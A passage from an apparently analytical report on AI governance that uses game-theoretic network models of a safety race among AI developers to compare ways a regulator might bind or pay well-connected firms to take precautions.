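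Any map will also have gaps. The FTC staff had access to internal documents, but had to combine, anonymise or black out confidential details before publishing. The CMA calls some partnerships "complex and opaque", and Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS similarly complains that companies often disclose the terms of these deals poorly. A missing tie matters more on a small map, where one undisclosed investor would bring OpenAI level with Anthropic.

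Real ties change quickly, whereas those in the simulations stay fixed. In the three partnerships the FTC studied, Anthropic had two investors and OpenAI had one. On the later map, Anthropic has four and OpenAI has three. Announced sums are also unreliable. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, quotes a report that Nvidia had agreed to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI, but a year later Liu and Mishra put its investment at $30 billion. Baker expects Nvidia to finance fewer of its customers after the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. An outside body would therefore have to update its map regularly. It would be safer choosing firms that remain near the centre under several definitions of a tie than choosing the firm with the most ties on one map.

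## How unequal ties change compliance before any interference

Unequal ties can change how many developers take precautions even if no outside body intervenes. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by running the race on each of the four structures described earlier and letting developers copy one another. They varied the disaster risk and the exposure probability in steps of 0.05, and the speed of unsafe developers in steps of 0.25. They averaged each result for a type of scale-free network over 250 runs.

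Developers on the square lattice behaved almost exactly as they did in the well-mixed population, except that a little safe behaviour appeared near the top of the early-race dilemma region. Giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four made no real difference. Limiting whom developers meet therefore does little by itself if they all have the same number of ties.

Scale-free networks changed the outcome under most of the conditions tested. In the early race, safe behaviour became common over a much wider range of disaster risks, and more so on the highly clustered networks. Unequal ties helped most in the upper part of the dilemma region, which runs from a risk of 0.33 to 0.78 at an unsafe speed of 1.5. At a risk of 0.5, the clustered networks did clearly better than the others. Neither type helped much near the bottom of the region, and the region shrank but did not disappear.

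Highly connected developers, or hubs, led the change in compliance. Cimpeanu and colleagues counted a developer as a hub if it had at least a third as many ties as the best-connected one. In the upper part of the dilemma region, hubs were noticeably more likely than other developers to behave safely. At risks below the dilemma region, they led the industry towards unsafe behaviour.

In the late race, unequal ties made developers take more risks where those in a well-mixed population had been too cautious, which raises welfare as the model defines it. But unsafe behaviour sometimes persisted at disaster risks where safety would have been collectively better. Cimpeanu and colleagues claim that unequal ties make unsafe development less viable in both kinds of race, though this fits the early race better than the late one.

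### Why developers copy the safe hub

In a small example, two stars are joined by a tie between their hubs. Each hub also has nine partners that have no other ties. Every developer in one star is safe, and every developer in the other is unsafe. The payoffs are the same as in the early-race example. When two safe developers are paired, they earn 51 each, and two unsafe ones earn 38.25 each. In a mixed pair, the safe developer earns 1.8 and the unsafe one earns 75.6.

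The safe hub earns 460.8, like the hub in the earlier example. The unsafe hub earns 9 × 38.25 + 75.6, or 419.85. On the tie between them the unsafe hub does far better, but the safe hub has the higher total, so the unsafe hub will almost certainly copy it when it compares the two. The number of partners decides the result:

| Partners per hub | Safe hub earns | Unsafe hub earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256.8 | 266.85 |
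| 6 | 307.8 | 305.1 |
| 9 | 460.8 | 419.85 |
| 50 | 2,551.8 | 1,988.1 |

With five partners or fewer, the unsafe hub earns more than the safe hub. Each extra partner raises the safe hub's payoff relative to the unsafe hub's by 12.75, because a pair of safe developers earns more than a pair of unsafe ones.

With $n$ partners per hub, the safe hub earns more when

$$n\,\Pi_{SS} + \Pi_{SU} > n\,\Pi_{UU} + \Pi_{US}$$

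If $n$ is 1, this is the risk-dominance test, which tells which behaviour spreads in a well-mixed population. As $n$ grows, the single tie between the hubs matters less and the condition approaches $\Pi_{SS} > \Pi_{UU}$, the test of which behaviour is collectively better. Large hubs therefore bring what spreads closer to what pays developers as a group. In an early race, leaving out ordinary income, the condition becomes

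$$p_r > 1 - \frac{n}{s(n+2)}$$

At an unsafe speed of 1.5, a safe hub with one partner wins when the disaster risk is above 0.78. This threshold falls to 0.45 with nine partners and 0.36 with fifty, but never below 0.33, the lower limit of the dilemma region.

This comparison can favour safety only after the stars have formed, with each hub's partners behaving as it does. Simulations start with a random mixture, and an unsafe hub does very well while it still has safe partners to outrun. If four of each hub's nine partners are safe, the safe hub earns 214.8 and the unsafe one 569.25. But a partner with one tie compares itself with its hub about once per generation, while a hub with ten ties compares itself with any particular neighbour only about once every ten generations. The partners have therefore usually copied their own hub before the hubs compare themselves with each other. By then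 the unsafe hub has lost its advantage, because its partners have become unsafe too.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, describe the same sequence in a simpler game. Each hub first gathers imitators. When the hubs later meet, the cooperative hub wins, and the losing hub and its imitators switch to cooperation.

In the two-star example, that last step can fail. A hub that has just turned safe still has nine unsafe partners, so it earns 67.2 (9 × 1.8 + 51), while each partner now earns 75.6 from it. The hub will probably copy a partner and become unsafe again. With fourteen or more partners, it would earn at least 76.2, and its partners would start to copy it. A smaller hub needs a second safe neighbour, which would raise its earnings to 116.4. Clustering may help because two linked hubs in a clustered network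 often share partners, some of which may already be safe.

Partners copy a hub even when its behaviour is bad for it, which may explain the late-race result. In a late race with an exposure probability of 0.6 and a disaster risk of 0.3, where safety is collectively better, a safe partner of an unsafe hub earns 2.04 per round from their tie, while the hub earns 0.68. But with ten such ties the hub earns 6.8 in total, so the partner copies it and gives up the better strategy. Masuda's *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* attributes the success of hubs in general to how many connections they have, not to how well they play.

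### When developers compare averages instead

All of these results depend on adding up a developer's earnings over its ties. When Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged those earnings instead, only a slight improvement remained in the early-race dilemma region, and under some late-race conditions undesirable unsafe behaviour was more common than on the lattice or in the well-mixed population.

In a star network, a safe hub with nine safe partners and one unsafe partner earns 460.8 in total, but its average is only 46.08 per tie. The unsafe partner earns 75.6 on its only tie, so the hub copies that partner. Adding more safe partners doesn't help, because the hub's average can never exceed 51.

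With averaged payoffs, the safe hub would still beat the unsafe hub, by 46.08 to 41.99. But it would struggle to stay safe when any small neighbour can do better by cutting corners. Szolnoki and colleagues found the same pattern when payoffs were almost entirely averaged. Cooperators still occupied the hubs most of the time, but they kept losing them to intruders and so could not spread cooperation from them.

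Their study also covers the ground between the two ways of counting. They gave each player a payoff of

$$\alpha \times \text{total} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{average}$$

and lowered $\alpha$ from one to zero. Cooperation declined steadily. With totals, it dominated even when cheating a cooperator paid up to twice as much as mutual cooperation. With averages, it all but died out once cheating paid more than 1.2 times as much. In the early-race example the ratio is about 1.5. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) likewise reports far more cooperation with totals than with averages, and an intermediate amount under a third way of counting.

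A small weight on totals can be enough to keep a hub safe, though, so developers don't have to ignore averages altogether for unequal ties to help. In the star example, the safe hub with one unsafe partner stays ahead of that partner as long as $\alpha$ is above about 0.07.

Averaging also implies a high cost for maintaining ties, since it removes about 415 of the safe hub's 460.8 payoff, or 41 per tie. If each tie instead had a fixed cost, the hub would stay ahead of its unsafe partner until that cost reached about 43 per round. A hub with only two safe neighbours out of ten would fall behind at about 4.5. In Masuda's simulations, which begin with half the players cooperating, a cost of about a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation stopped hubs from leading. A cost equal to the whole reward removed the advantage of scale-free networks.

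The initial level of cooperation also matters. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) started with no cooperators, who could appear only through rare random changes. Scoring players by total payoff still produced more cooperation than scoring them by average payoff. The gap narrowed as the average number of ties rose from 4 to 16, because cooperation became less common under total payoffs and more common under average payoffs. When they switched to a game in which cooperating with a cheat leaves a player worse off than cheating back, as it does in the early race, cooperation survived only where the temptation to cheat was small.

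In the race model, if nearly all developers already cut corners, a lone safe hub with ten unsafe neighbours would earn 18 while each neighbour earned at least 75.6, so the hub would soon start cutting corners too.

### Which way of counting fits real firms

Adding up a developer's payoffs across all its ties makes sense when it meets different rivals in different markets, since it can profit in each one. The race model awards a separate prize on every tie, so a developer with fifty ties could win fifty prizes of 10,000. But if all its rivals are after the same prize, such as being first to build a far more capable system, having more rivals does not multiply the winnings, and the total exaggerates the hub's success.

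A safe developer in the model pays for its precautions again on every tie, although a real developer can test an AI system once and sell it in many markets. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2019) shows that whether such costs are fixed or grow with the number of neighbours can change which behaviour spreads on an unequal network. If a hub with ten safe neighbours paid for its precautions only once, its earnings in a late race would rise from about 10 to 19 per round. In an early race, the same saving would raise them from 510 to 519. A single charge would therefore make safe hubs more attractive to copy, mainly in late races.

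What other firms can observe also matters. Rivals can often see a company's total revenue or market value, but not what it earns from each market. But investors may care more about the return on each dollar than about size.

Averages are probably the better approximation for the few laboratories competing to build the most capable systems, because they largely seek the same prize and may all compete with one another. Unequal ties would then do little to improve safety. Totals are more plausible for the many smaller developers that sell different products, where a large firm's example could spread further. But this reasoning assumes that people running firms copy whoever earns most, and experiments with human players have found no comparable network effect.

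### Does inequality reduce the need for regulation?

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that unequal ties lessen the need for regulation. They suggest making networks more unequal to ease the race, but leave the methods to future research. They still recommend governing races that are early or whose time-scale is unknown.

Their conclusion follows from the model only if welfare means developers' earnings. In the earlier calculation, when a disaster harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer, safety becomes collectively better above a risk of 0.17 instead of 0.33. At a risk of 0.25, an unsafe hub still earns more than a safe one however many partners they have, so larger hubs would spread the unsafe behaviour that the public needs the body to prevent. In the model, a disaster is also as likely at a hub as at a small firm and causes the same proportional loss, although a real failure at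 a hub could affect far more customers.

The model also leaves out market power. A developer with many ties may be able to raise prices, keep out new competitors or resist the body that supervises it, but in the model its size only makes it more worth copying. An outside body that encouraged concentration to improve safety would also depend more on how a few firms behaved, and would struggle to reverse the change if those firms proved unsafe.

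The gains may also be very unequal. When everyone in the nine-partner star is safe, ignoring the tie between hubs, the hub earns 459 and each partner 51. The partners still earn more than the 38.25 they would get if everyone were unsafe, but only because precautions cost them just 1 per round. If precautions cost a small firm more than 13.75 per round, it would earn less in a safe industry than in an unsafe one, yet it would still copy the hub. McAvoy and colleagues found similar outcomes in networks with a closely connected core and a periphery tied only to that core. Helpful behaviour could spread in these networks even when its total cost exceeded its total benefit, and the core gained while the periphery lost.

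The simulations also don't show that safety would arrive in time, since they measure behaviour near the end of a long run. In one run described by Szolnoki and colleagues, the last uncooperative hub stayed uncooperative for about 16,000 rounds, with each player getting on average one chance per round to copy a neighbour. If firms reconsidered their safety practices once a month, that many rounds would take more than 1,300 years. Their game and network differ from those of the AI race, so this figure is not a forecast, but an early race could easily end before its hubs had settled on safety.

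## Choosing which firms to bind first

An outside body can bind some hubs to safe behaviour, by contract or by law, rather than wait for them to settle on it by themselves. Other developers can then copy those hubs. The body can rarely bind every firm at once, so it has to decide which to bind first.

### Binding firms in order of their ties

The simplest rule is to start with the firm that has the most ties and work downwards. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this rule on their scale-free networks of 1,000 developers. They fixed the best-connected developer to safe behaviour, then the next, and so on through the top 10%. They did this at two disaster risks in each kind of race:

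| Race | Disaster risk | Collectively better | Effect of binding the best-connected firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | safe | safety rises sharply with the first hubs, then levels off |
| Early | 0.1 | unsafe | unsafe behaviour declines gradually |
| Late | 0.3 | safe | one bound hub turns most runs safe |
| Late | 0.1 | unsafe | one bound hub turns most runs safe |

In the early race at a risk of 0.5, binding the hubs produced the sharp rise. Binding the best-connected medium-degree firms added a smaller gain, and further commitments changed little. The effect was stronger on the highly clustered networks. When the researchers bound the same 10% in reverse order, leaving the largest hubs until last, the sharp rise disappeared.

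In the late race, hubs left to themselves tend to skip precautions, whether or not that is collectively better. Binding only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make every developer safe in most runs. This raises welfare when the disaster risk is 0.3, but lowers it when the risk is 0.1 because it suppresses useful innovation.

Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that binding a few well-connected firms is a sensible policy even for a body that doesn't know what kind of race it faces. Their results support this better for early races than for late ones. If the body binds these firms in an early race that needs no interference, most other developers carry on as before, whereas the effects of the same mistake in a late race spread to everyone. The researchers suggest that developers who respond to their rivals' behaviour might prevent this harm, but did not simulate such developers.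 They also chose the four disaster risks for clear illustration, so the size of the effect at other risks is less certain.

Binding firms achieved very little in the well-mixed population, even when the researchers bound 10% of all developers. With the early-race payoffs and a disaster risk of one half, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one no matter how many of its rivals are safe. A committed firm with no more ties than its neighbours therefore never earns more than the unsafe ones, so they have no reason to copy it. If the leading AI laboratories all compete with one another, binding three of them might make those three safe but lead few others to follow.

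### A bound hub with nine partners

A star network shows what a committed firm needs before others copy it. Suppose the body binds a hub with nine partners that have no other ties, in an early race with the same payoffs as before. If every partner is unsafe, the hub earns 9 × 1.8, or 16.2 per round, while each partner earns 75.6. The partners will not copy it. Each partner that is already safe adds 49.2 to the hub's earnings:

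| Safe partners | Bound hub earns | Each unsafe partner earns | Payment needed for the hub to earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 75.6 | more than 59.4 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 75.6 | more than 10.2 |
| 2 | 114.6 | 75.6 | none |

If two of the hub's partners are safe, the hub already earns more than the other seven, and they will almost certainly switch too. If none are safe, the body can pay the hub until two partners have switched and then stop. A payment just above 59.4 gives each partner a slightly better than even chance of switching when it compares itself with the hub, while a payment of 65 makes switching almost certain at the strength of imitation used in the simulations. A hub with more than 42 partners would need no payment even if all of them were unsafe, because it collects 1.8 from each.

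In a late race, the bound hub earns more than its partners, even if it gets no extra money and they are all unsafe. With an exposure probability of 0.6 and a disaster risk of 0.1, it earns 2.04 from each unsafe partner, or 18.4 in total, while each partner earns 0.88. This helps explain why binding one hub was enough.

The simulations probably exaggerate the power of that one hub, however. Simulated developers change only by copying a neighbour and never experiment at random, whereas real firms would go on trying shortcuts. Once every simulated developer is safe, none has an unsafe neighbour to copy, so safety is permanent. The industry can't become permanently unsafe, because the hub is bound to stay safe.

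### Giving committed firms money or speed

If neighbours copy high earners, making committed firms richer should lead more neighbours to copy them. Cimpeanu and colleagues tried this in the early race on highly clustered networks. They bound a randomly chosen tenth of the hubs and added 10 million to each one's payoff, enough that any neighbour comparing itself with the hub would copy it. In a separate test, they credited the committed firms with extra speed worth $sB/W$ per round. With $s = 2$, this was 200, the amount an unsafe developer running at double speed would get per round for winning.

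Both measures helped only slightly. The money helped more when the disaster risk was low, and the speed helped more when the risk was high. Neither resolved the early race.

One reason is probably the small number of firms. In a scale-free network of this size, only about ten developers would have enough ties to count as hubs, so a tenth of the hubs is one or two firms.

The payoffs suggest another reason. A partner might have two ties, one to the funded hub and one to an unsafe developer whose only other neighbour is also unsafe. The partner copies the hub and becomes safe. It then earns 52.8, with 51 from the hub and 1.8 from the unsafe developer. The unsafe developer earns 113.85, with 75.6 from the partner and 38.25 from its other neighbour. It therefore has no reason to copy the partner, and the partner will copy it the next time the two compare earnings. As a result, the partner switches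 back and forth and is safe only about half the time. The hub's 10 million gives only its direct neighbours a reason to become safe.

In the late race, the same partner would earn 3.05 after turning safe, while its unsafe neighbour would earn 2.04. The neighbour would then usually copy it, and safe behaviour could keep spreading through the network without any funding.

In an early race, a firm whose only partners are two bound hubs has no unsafe neighbour to copy, so it stays safe. This may be why binding many of the best-connected firms together worked so much better than heavily funding one or two. A body with a fixed budget for an early race might do better to bind several linked hubs than to fund one of them heavily.

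### Ranking firms by what each payment achieves

A body that pays firms could rank them by how much change each payment would cause. Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, designed an algorithm for this. They assume that one firm at a time reconsiders its behaviour and copies the highest earner among its neighbours and itself. Applied to safety, the algorithm works as follows:

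1. Wait until copying has stopped, then list the safe firms that still have an unsafe neighbour.
2. For each listed firm, find the smallest payment that would make an unsafe neighbour copy it. The payment must lift the firm above every unsafe firm with which that neighbour compares it.
3. Simulate the copying that would follow until it stops again.
4. Pay the firm with the highest ratio of progress to payment, and repeat from the new state until every firm is safe or the money runs out.

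The ratio in the last step is

$$\frac{\Delta\Phi}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the payment to firm $i$ and $\Phi$ is the number of safe neighbours each firm has, added up over all firms. Each firm that turns safe raises $\Phi$ by its own number of ties, so converting a well-connected firm counts for more.

Suppose two separate stars like the one above each have a bound hub and nine partners. In the first star, all nine partners are unsafe. In the second, one is already safe. Paying the first hub about 59.4 would convert nine partners, or 0.15 per unit paid. Paying the second about 10.2 would convert eight, or 0.78 per unit paid. The algorithm therefore starts with the second hub, although both hubs have the same number of ties.

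Riehl and colleagues compared the algorithm with simpler rules on networks that varied in size, in density of ties and in how much payoffs differed between agents. For networks of 20 agents, they also found the cheapest possible plan by trying every sequence. The average payments needed were:

| Rule for choosing whom to pay | Varying size | Varying density | Varying payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
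| Most ties first | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.120 |
| The algorithm | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Cheapest possible | not computed | 0.063 | 0.116 |

Choosing firms at random cost between 22% and 96% more than using the algorithm. Starting with the firms that had the most ties cost at most about 3% more, so a body that knows only each firm's number of ties might lose little by using this simpler rule. But the tests used networks made by placing agents at random on a square and linking those that were close together, which produces no very large hubs. The gap between the simpler rule and the algorithm could be wider on a scale-free network.

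The algorithm also comes with a guarantee, but the race does not meet its condition. Riehl and colleagues prove that payments never cause a safe agent to turn unsafe, and that the final state does not depend on who moves first, as long as every agent earns most when its neighbours behave as it does. In the early race, an unsafe developer earns 75.6 against a safe rival and only 38.25 against an unsafe one. Each firm that turns safe therefore raises the earnings of its unsafe neighbours, and other firms may copy those neighbours. The late race fails the condition too, since a safe developer earns more against an unsafe rival than against a safe one. A body could still use the algorithm to search for good targets, but it would have to simulate many orders of events.

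*Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) offers a later version that counts the firms converted per unit paid, regardless of how many ties each firm has. Its theory also covers populations in which some agents copy others and the rest choose their best reply. For these mixed populations, the guarantee again requires payoffs that reward matching one's neighbours, and the race's payoffs do not.

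### Finding the key player

Economists have studied target selection with models in which each firm chooses its best response to what its neighbours do. *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) models players who each choose how much of an activity to undertake, and who do more of it when their neighbours do more. The key player is the one whose removal would reduce total activity the most.

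If the activity is cutting corners, a firm bound to safety does none of it. For the firm's neighbours, this has the same effect as removing the firm from the network, so the formula for the key player can also identify which firm to bind. Let $G$ be a table with a 1 for each pair of tied firms and a 0 for every other pair, and let $a$ be the strength of influence along a tie. Then

$$M = (I - aG)^{-1} = I + aG + a^2G^2 + \dots$$

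The entry $m_{ij}$ counts all the paths from firm $i$ to firm $j$, including indirect ones, with each extra step reducing a path's weight by the factor $a$. The series has a finite sum only if $a$ is small enough. Two measures follow:

$$u_i = \sum_j m_{ij}, \qquad v_i = \frac{u_i^2}{m_{ii}}$$

Bonacich centrality determines how much a firm cuts corners once all the influences have spread through the network. The measure that Ballester and colleagues call intercentrality adds to this the firm's contribution to everyone else's corner-cutting. The key player is the firm with the highest intercentrality.

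They illustrate the difference with a network of 11 players. Player 1 connects two close-knit groups of five. Player 2 belongs to one of the groups and has more direct ties than player 1.

| | Weak influence ($a$ = 0.1) | Strong influence ($a$ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: centrality | 1.75 | 8.33 |
| Player 1: intercentrality | 2.92 | 41.67 |
| Player 2: centrality | 1.88 | 9.17 |
| Player 2: intercentrality | 3.28 | 40.33 |

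When influence is weak, player 2 is more central than player 1, and removing it also reduces activity more. When influence is strong, player 2 is still more central, but removing player 1 reduces activity more because it cuts the indirect paths between the groups. A body that bound the most central firm would therefore choose the wrong one when influence is strong.

Choosing several firms is harder than choosing one because the best group may not include the best single target. When influence is strong, picking the best single target and then the best addition gives players 1 and 2, but the best pair is players 2 and 7. That pair leaves out player 1, the connecting player. *Who's who in networks. Wanted* (Temurshoev, 2008) extends the theory from a key player to a key group.

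On the earlier map of eight firms, the best-connected targets can share neighbours. Anthropic and OpenAI are together tied to four other firms (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia). Anthropic and Nvidia are together tied to five, because Nvidia adds OpenAI and Meta. If one safe example were enough to persuade a neighbour, as in the late race, binding Anthropic and Nvidia would reach more firms. In an early race, where a single example often fails to hold, Anthropic and OpenAI might be the better pair because three firms are tied to both. This comparison assumes that firms copy along investment ties, which nobody has shown.

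### When neighbours' efforts offset each other

Key-player theory, as applied here, assumes that one firm's corner-cutting encourages its neighbours to cut corners, which makes their actions strategic complements. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) also covers strategic substitutes, where one player's action discourages its neighbours from acting. In the paper's model, a planner can raise or lower every player's incentive to act, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. The best targets depend on whether actions are complements or substitutes.

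Precautions in the race game can be either complements or substitutes. In the early race, at a disaster risk of one half, taking precautions lowers a developer's payoff by 24.6 per round against a safe rival and by 36.45 against an unsafe one. A rival's safety reduces this loss, so precautions are complements. In the late race, at a disaster risk of 0.1, a safe developer earns 0.13 more than an unsafe one when the rival is safe, and 0.88 more when the rival is unsafe. Precautions are substitutes in this case because a rival's safety weakens the incentive to be safe.

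When players' efforts are complements, a planner with a large budget should encourage each player in proportion to its eigenvector centrality, which is high for players whose neighbours also score highly. This broadly supports starting with hubs. When efforts are substitutes, Galeotti and colleagues show that the planner should divide the network into two groups with most ties between them, then encourage one group and discourage the other. Encouraging both a central player and its neighbours is wasteful, because more effort by one leads the other to do less.

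In a star network with nine partners around a hub, the planner should push the hub three times as hard as each partner, whether efforts reinforce or offset each other. Suppose a change in one player's action changes a neighbour's by a tenth as much. If efforts reinforce each other, the planner should push the hub and partners in the same direction, which multiplies the direct effect by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43. If efforts offset each other, that push has only 1/(1 + 0.3), or 0.77, of its direct effect, so the planner should push the partners in the opposite direction to the hub, which restores the multiplier to 1.43.

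An outside body could not adopt this plan for a late race unchanged. The planner in the theory maximises total welfare and may accept less effort from half the players, but a body responsible for safety can hardly encourage half the industry to drop its precautions. The body could still avoid spending money on the neighbours of firms it has already bound.

The economic theory and the simulations also give different predictions about how binding a hub affects its neighbours in a late race. Neighbours that copy high earners become safe too, but those that calculate their best reply have less reason to be safe when the hub is safe. The choice of targets therefore depends on how firms make decisions.

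### Hubs that resist or gain influence over the body

The simulations fix a hub's behaviour and do not model whether it would agree. In the early-race star, an unsafe hub with nine unsafe partners earns 344.25 per round. Binding it to act safely cuts this to 16.2, a loss of about 328. That loss is more than five times the payment needed to get other firms to copy the hub, so a body that offered only that payment could expect the hub to refuse or to fight the obligation in court.

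If all nine partners turn safe as planned, the hub earns 459, more than it did at the start. But it could earn 680.4 by dropping its precautions while its partners kept theirs, so the body cannot relax its checks once safety has spread. Some hubs might also avoid the obligation by moving out of the body's reach. Ballester and colleagues suggest an extension in which players first decide whether to stay in the network, but the race simulations do not include that choice.

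A hub might also accept the commitment in exchange for a say in what counts as a precaution. It would have strong leverage because the plan depends on its example. If it secured a weak standard, its partners could copy that too, because an unsafe hub with nine safe partners earns 680.4 while each partner earns 1.8. A hub might instead ask for precautions so expensive that small competitors could not afford them. None of these models includes a firm that lobbies the body. Binding more than one hub at the start would at least make the body less dependent on any single firm.

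### Hubs that decline and maps that are wrong

In the simulations, a bound hub keeps all its ties however little it earns, but real partners can leave. For example, a commitment from Meta alone would have lost most of its reach in the 18 months after August 2024, as developers who build on open models turned to Qwen. Binding a firm can speed up its decline, because a bound firm develops more slowly than its unsafe rivals.

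The body could avoid this by applying the obligation to any firm for as long as it has more than a set number of ties in the network. Legal size thresholds work similarly. But this rule would give firms a reason to hide ties or stay just under the limit.

The damage from a wrong map of the network depends on the mistake. If the body confuses hubs with moderately connected firms, the reverse-order test suggests it will lose the sharp early rise in safety. If the network has no real hubs, the body may do little to improve safety beyond the firms it binds. If the body maps investment ties but firms copy their competitors, it may bind a firm that nobody imitates.

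Binding firms in stages would help the body notice such mistakes. After binding the first hub, it could wait to see whether the firms tied to that hub change their practices, and then choose the next. If the hub prospers and its neighbours still don't follow, the likely reason is that the body mapped the wrong ties or that firms don't copy success as they do in the model. If the neighbours follow but soon go back to cutting corners, the hub probably has influence but needs other bound firms nearby.

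## Paying firms to comply

A body that cannot bind a firm to precautions can pay it for each round in which it takes them. Most research on how to spread such payments over a network studies the Prisoner's Dilemma, not the AI race. In this game two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns $T$ by defecting against a cooperator, $R$ if both cooperate, $P$ if both defect and $S$ by cooperating with a defector, where

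$$T > R > P > S$$

As in the early-race example, defecting always pays more, although both players would do better if both cooperated.

### Where the game matches the race

If cooperating means taking precautions, the early race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the risk of disaster is between 0.33 and about two-thirds. In the worked example, at a risk of 0.5, a developer's payoff is 75.6 if it alone skips precautions ($T$), 51 if both developers take them ($R$), 38.25 if neither does ($P$) and 1.8 if it alone takes them ($S$). In the rest of the dilemma region, up to a risk of 0.78, a developer earns most by doing what its rival does, so payments may only have to get enough firms to start taking precautions. Outside the dilemma region, there is little reason to pay firms to comply.

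In a late race, being safe can be the equivalent of defecting. In the earlier late-race example, with a disaster risk of 0.1, each developer earns more by being safe, but all would earn more if none were. This is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a body that paid for safety would be paying the defectors. At higher disaster risks the late race is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the results below are a poor guide to it.

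The simulations match even the early race only loosely. They use a mild version of the game in which $R$ is 1, $T$ is 1.8, and both $P$ and $S$ are zero. Two defectors in the simulations earn nothing from each other, whereas two unsafe developers in the race earn three-quarters as much as two safe ones. A cooperator facing a defector would also earn no more by defecting, but a safe developer facing an unsafe one would earn 36.45 more per round by being unsafe. Both differences make cooperation easier to sustain in the simulations, so a payment that works there could be too small for the race.

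### Three rules for choosing whom to pay

*Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) compared three payment rules on the two kinds of scale-free network described earlier. Half the players, chosen at random, started as cooperators. In each generation, every player played the game with all its neighbours and added up its earnings. The outside body then added the endowment $\theta$ to the earnings of each cooperator that qualified, and all players reconsidered their behaviour.

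The researchers tried two kinds of copying. In one, 5,000 players each copied their highest-earning neighbour. In the other, which they consider more realistic, 2,000 players copied randomly chosen neighbours by the same kind of rule as in the race model. They used ten networks of each type and ran every combination of rule, threshold and payment 30 times on each network.

| Rule | Who gets paid | What the body must know | What drives the cost |
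|---|---|---|---|
| Population | every cooperator, whenever cooperators make up no more than a share $p_c$ of all players | the overall rate of cooperation | the number of cooperators, including those in no danger of defecting |
| Neighbourhood | a cooperator, if no more than a share $n_c$ of its neighbours cooperate | how each cooperator's neighbours behave | the number of cooperators near defectors, plus the cost of watching them |
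| Degree | a cooperator whose number of ties, relative to the best-connected player's, is above $c_I$ | each player's number of ties | few recipients, but very large payments to each |

Raising the threshold makes more players eligible under the population and neighbourhood rules, but fewer under the degree rule. The study's totals leave out the cost of collecting information, and including it would make the neighbourhood rule look worse.

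To see how the three rules differ, suppose a hub has nine partners, two partners comply, the hub does not, and the threshold for each rule is one half. The population rule pays both complying partners because only 20% of the ten firms comply. The neighbourhood rule also pays both because their only neighbour, the hub, is unsafe. The degree rule pays nobody. If the hub complies as well, the population rule pays all three firms, while the neighbourhood and degree rules pay only the hub. None of these rules pays a hub that is still unsafe, so they are very different from binding the hub to comply.

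The simulated players don't react to the scheme itself, but real firms might. Under a population rule, an industry close to the threshold would collect more by staying just below it. Under a neighbourhood rule, a complying firm would have reason to prefer unsafe partners.

### How a small payment can reduce cooperation

A payment that reaches many cooperators but is too small to win over defectors can leave fewer players cooperating than no payment at all. The payment keeps some players cooperating who would otherwise have given up, and the defectors next to them profit at their expense.

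Take a defector with ties to a cooperating hub and to two small firms that defect. The hub has three other partners, all cooperating. Each small firm also has a tie to an outlying cooperator, and each outlying cooperator has one cooperating partner of its own. Suppose the small firms reconsider their behaviour before the defector does, and the body pays every cooperator the same amount:

| Payment | Outlying cooperator earns | Small firm earns by defecting | What the small firms do | Defector then earns | Hub earns | Result |
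|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | keep defecting | 1.8 | 3 | the defector copies the hub |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | start cooperating | 5.4 | 4 | the hub copies the defector |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8 | start cooperating | 5.4 | 6 | the defector copies the hub |

With no payment, the defector can exploit only the hub, so it earns less than the hub and starts to cooperate. A payment of 1 gives the defector two more cooperators to exploit, and the defector then earns more than the hub. With a payment of 3, the hub still earns more than the defector. In this network, any payment between 0.8 and 2.4 can do harm.

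If the body carries on with the payment of 1, a cycle can develop:

1. The payment brings small firms back to cooperation beside a defector, but does not make the defector want to copy them.
2. The defector earns 1.8 from each of its cooperating neighbours and overtakes the hub, which copies it.
3. The hub now earns 5.4 from its three partners, while each partner earns only the payment, so they start defecting too.
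4. The defectors have few cooperators left to exploit and earn nothing from each other. Paid cooperators at the edge of the group now earn more than they do, and win some of them back.
5. These new cooperators stand beside the remaining defectors and qualify for payment, and the sequence starts again.

Cimpeanu and colleagues found such cycles with a payment of 5 and a population threshold of 80%. Two linked cooperators each earn 1 from their tie, so a payment of 5 is small only compared with the earnings of a hub, which has many ties. In the early race, a safe developer paired with another safe developer earns 51 per round, so the equivalent payment would be 255 per round.

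Cimpeanu, Han and Santos reported in *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (2019) that many of these cycles end in full cooperation, but only after about 250 generations and at prohibitive cost. They stopped their simulations with best-neighbour copying after 75 generations, when they considered the cost already too high to be of interest. The harm they report is therefore partly temporary, but an outside body would probably run out of money or political support before the recovery.

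In the AI race, cooperation might not recover, because the fourth step depends on defectors earning nothing from each other, and two unsafe developers earn 38.25 each. In the early-race example, a lone safe developer with four unsafe neighbours earns 7.2 per round, while each neighbour earns 190.35 if it also has three unsafe rivals. The body would then have to pay the safe developer more than 183 per round before any neighbour had a good reason to copy it. A smaller payment could increase unsafe behaviour without causing the collapse that brings cooperation back in the simulations.

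### What each rule achieved

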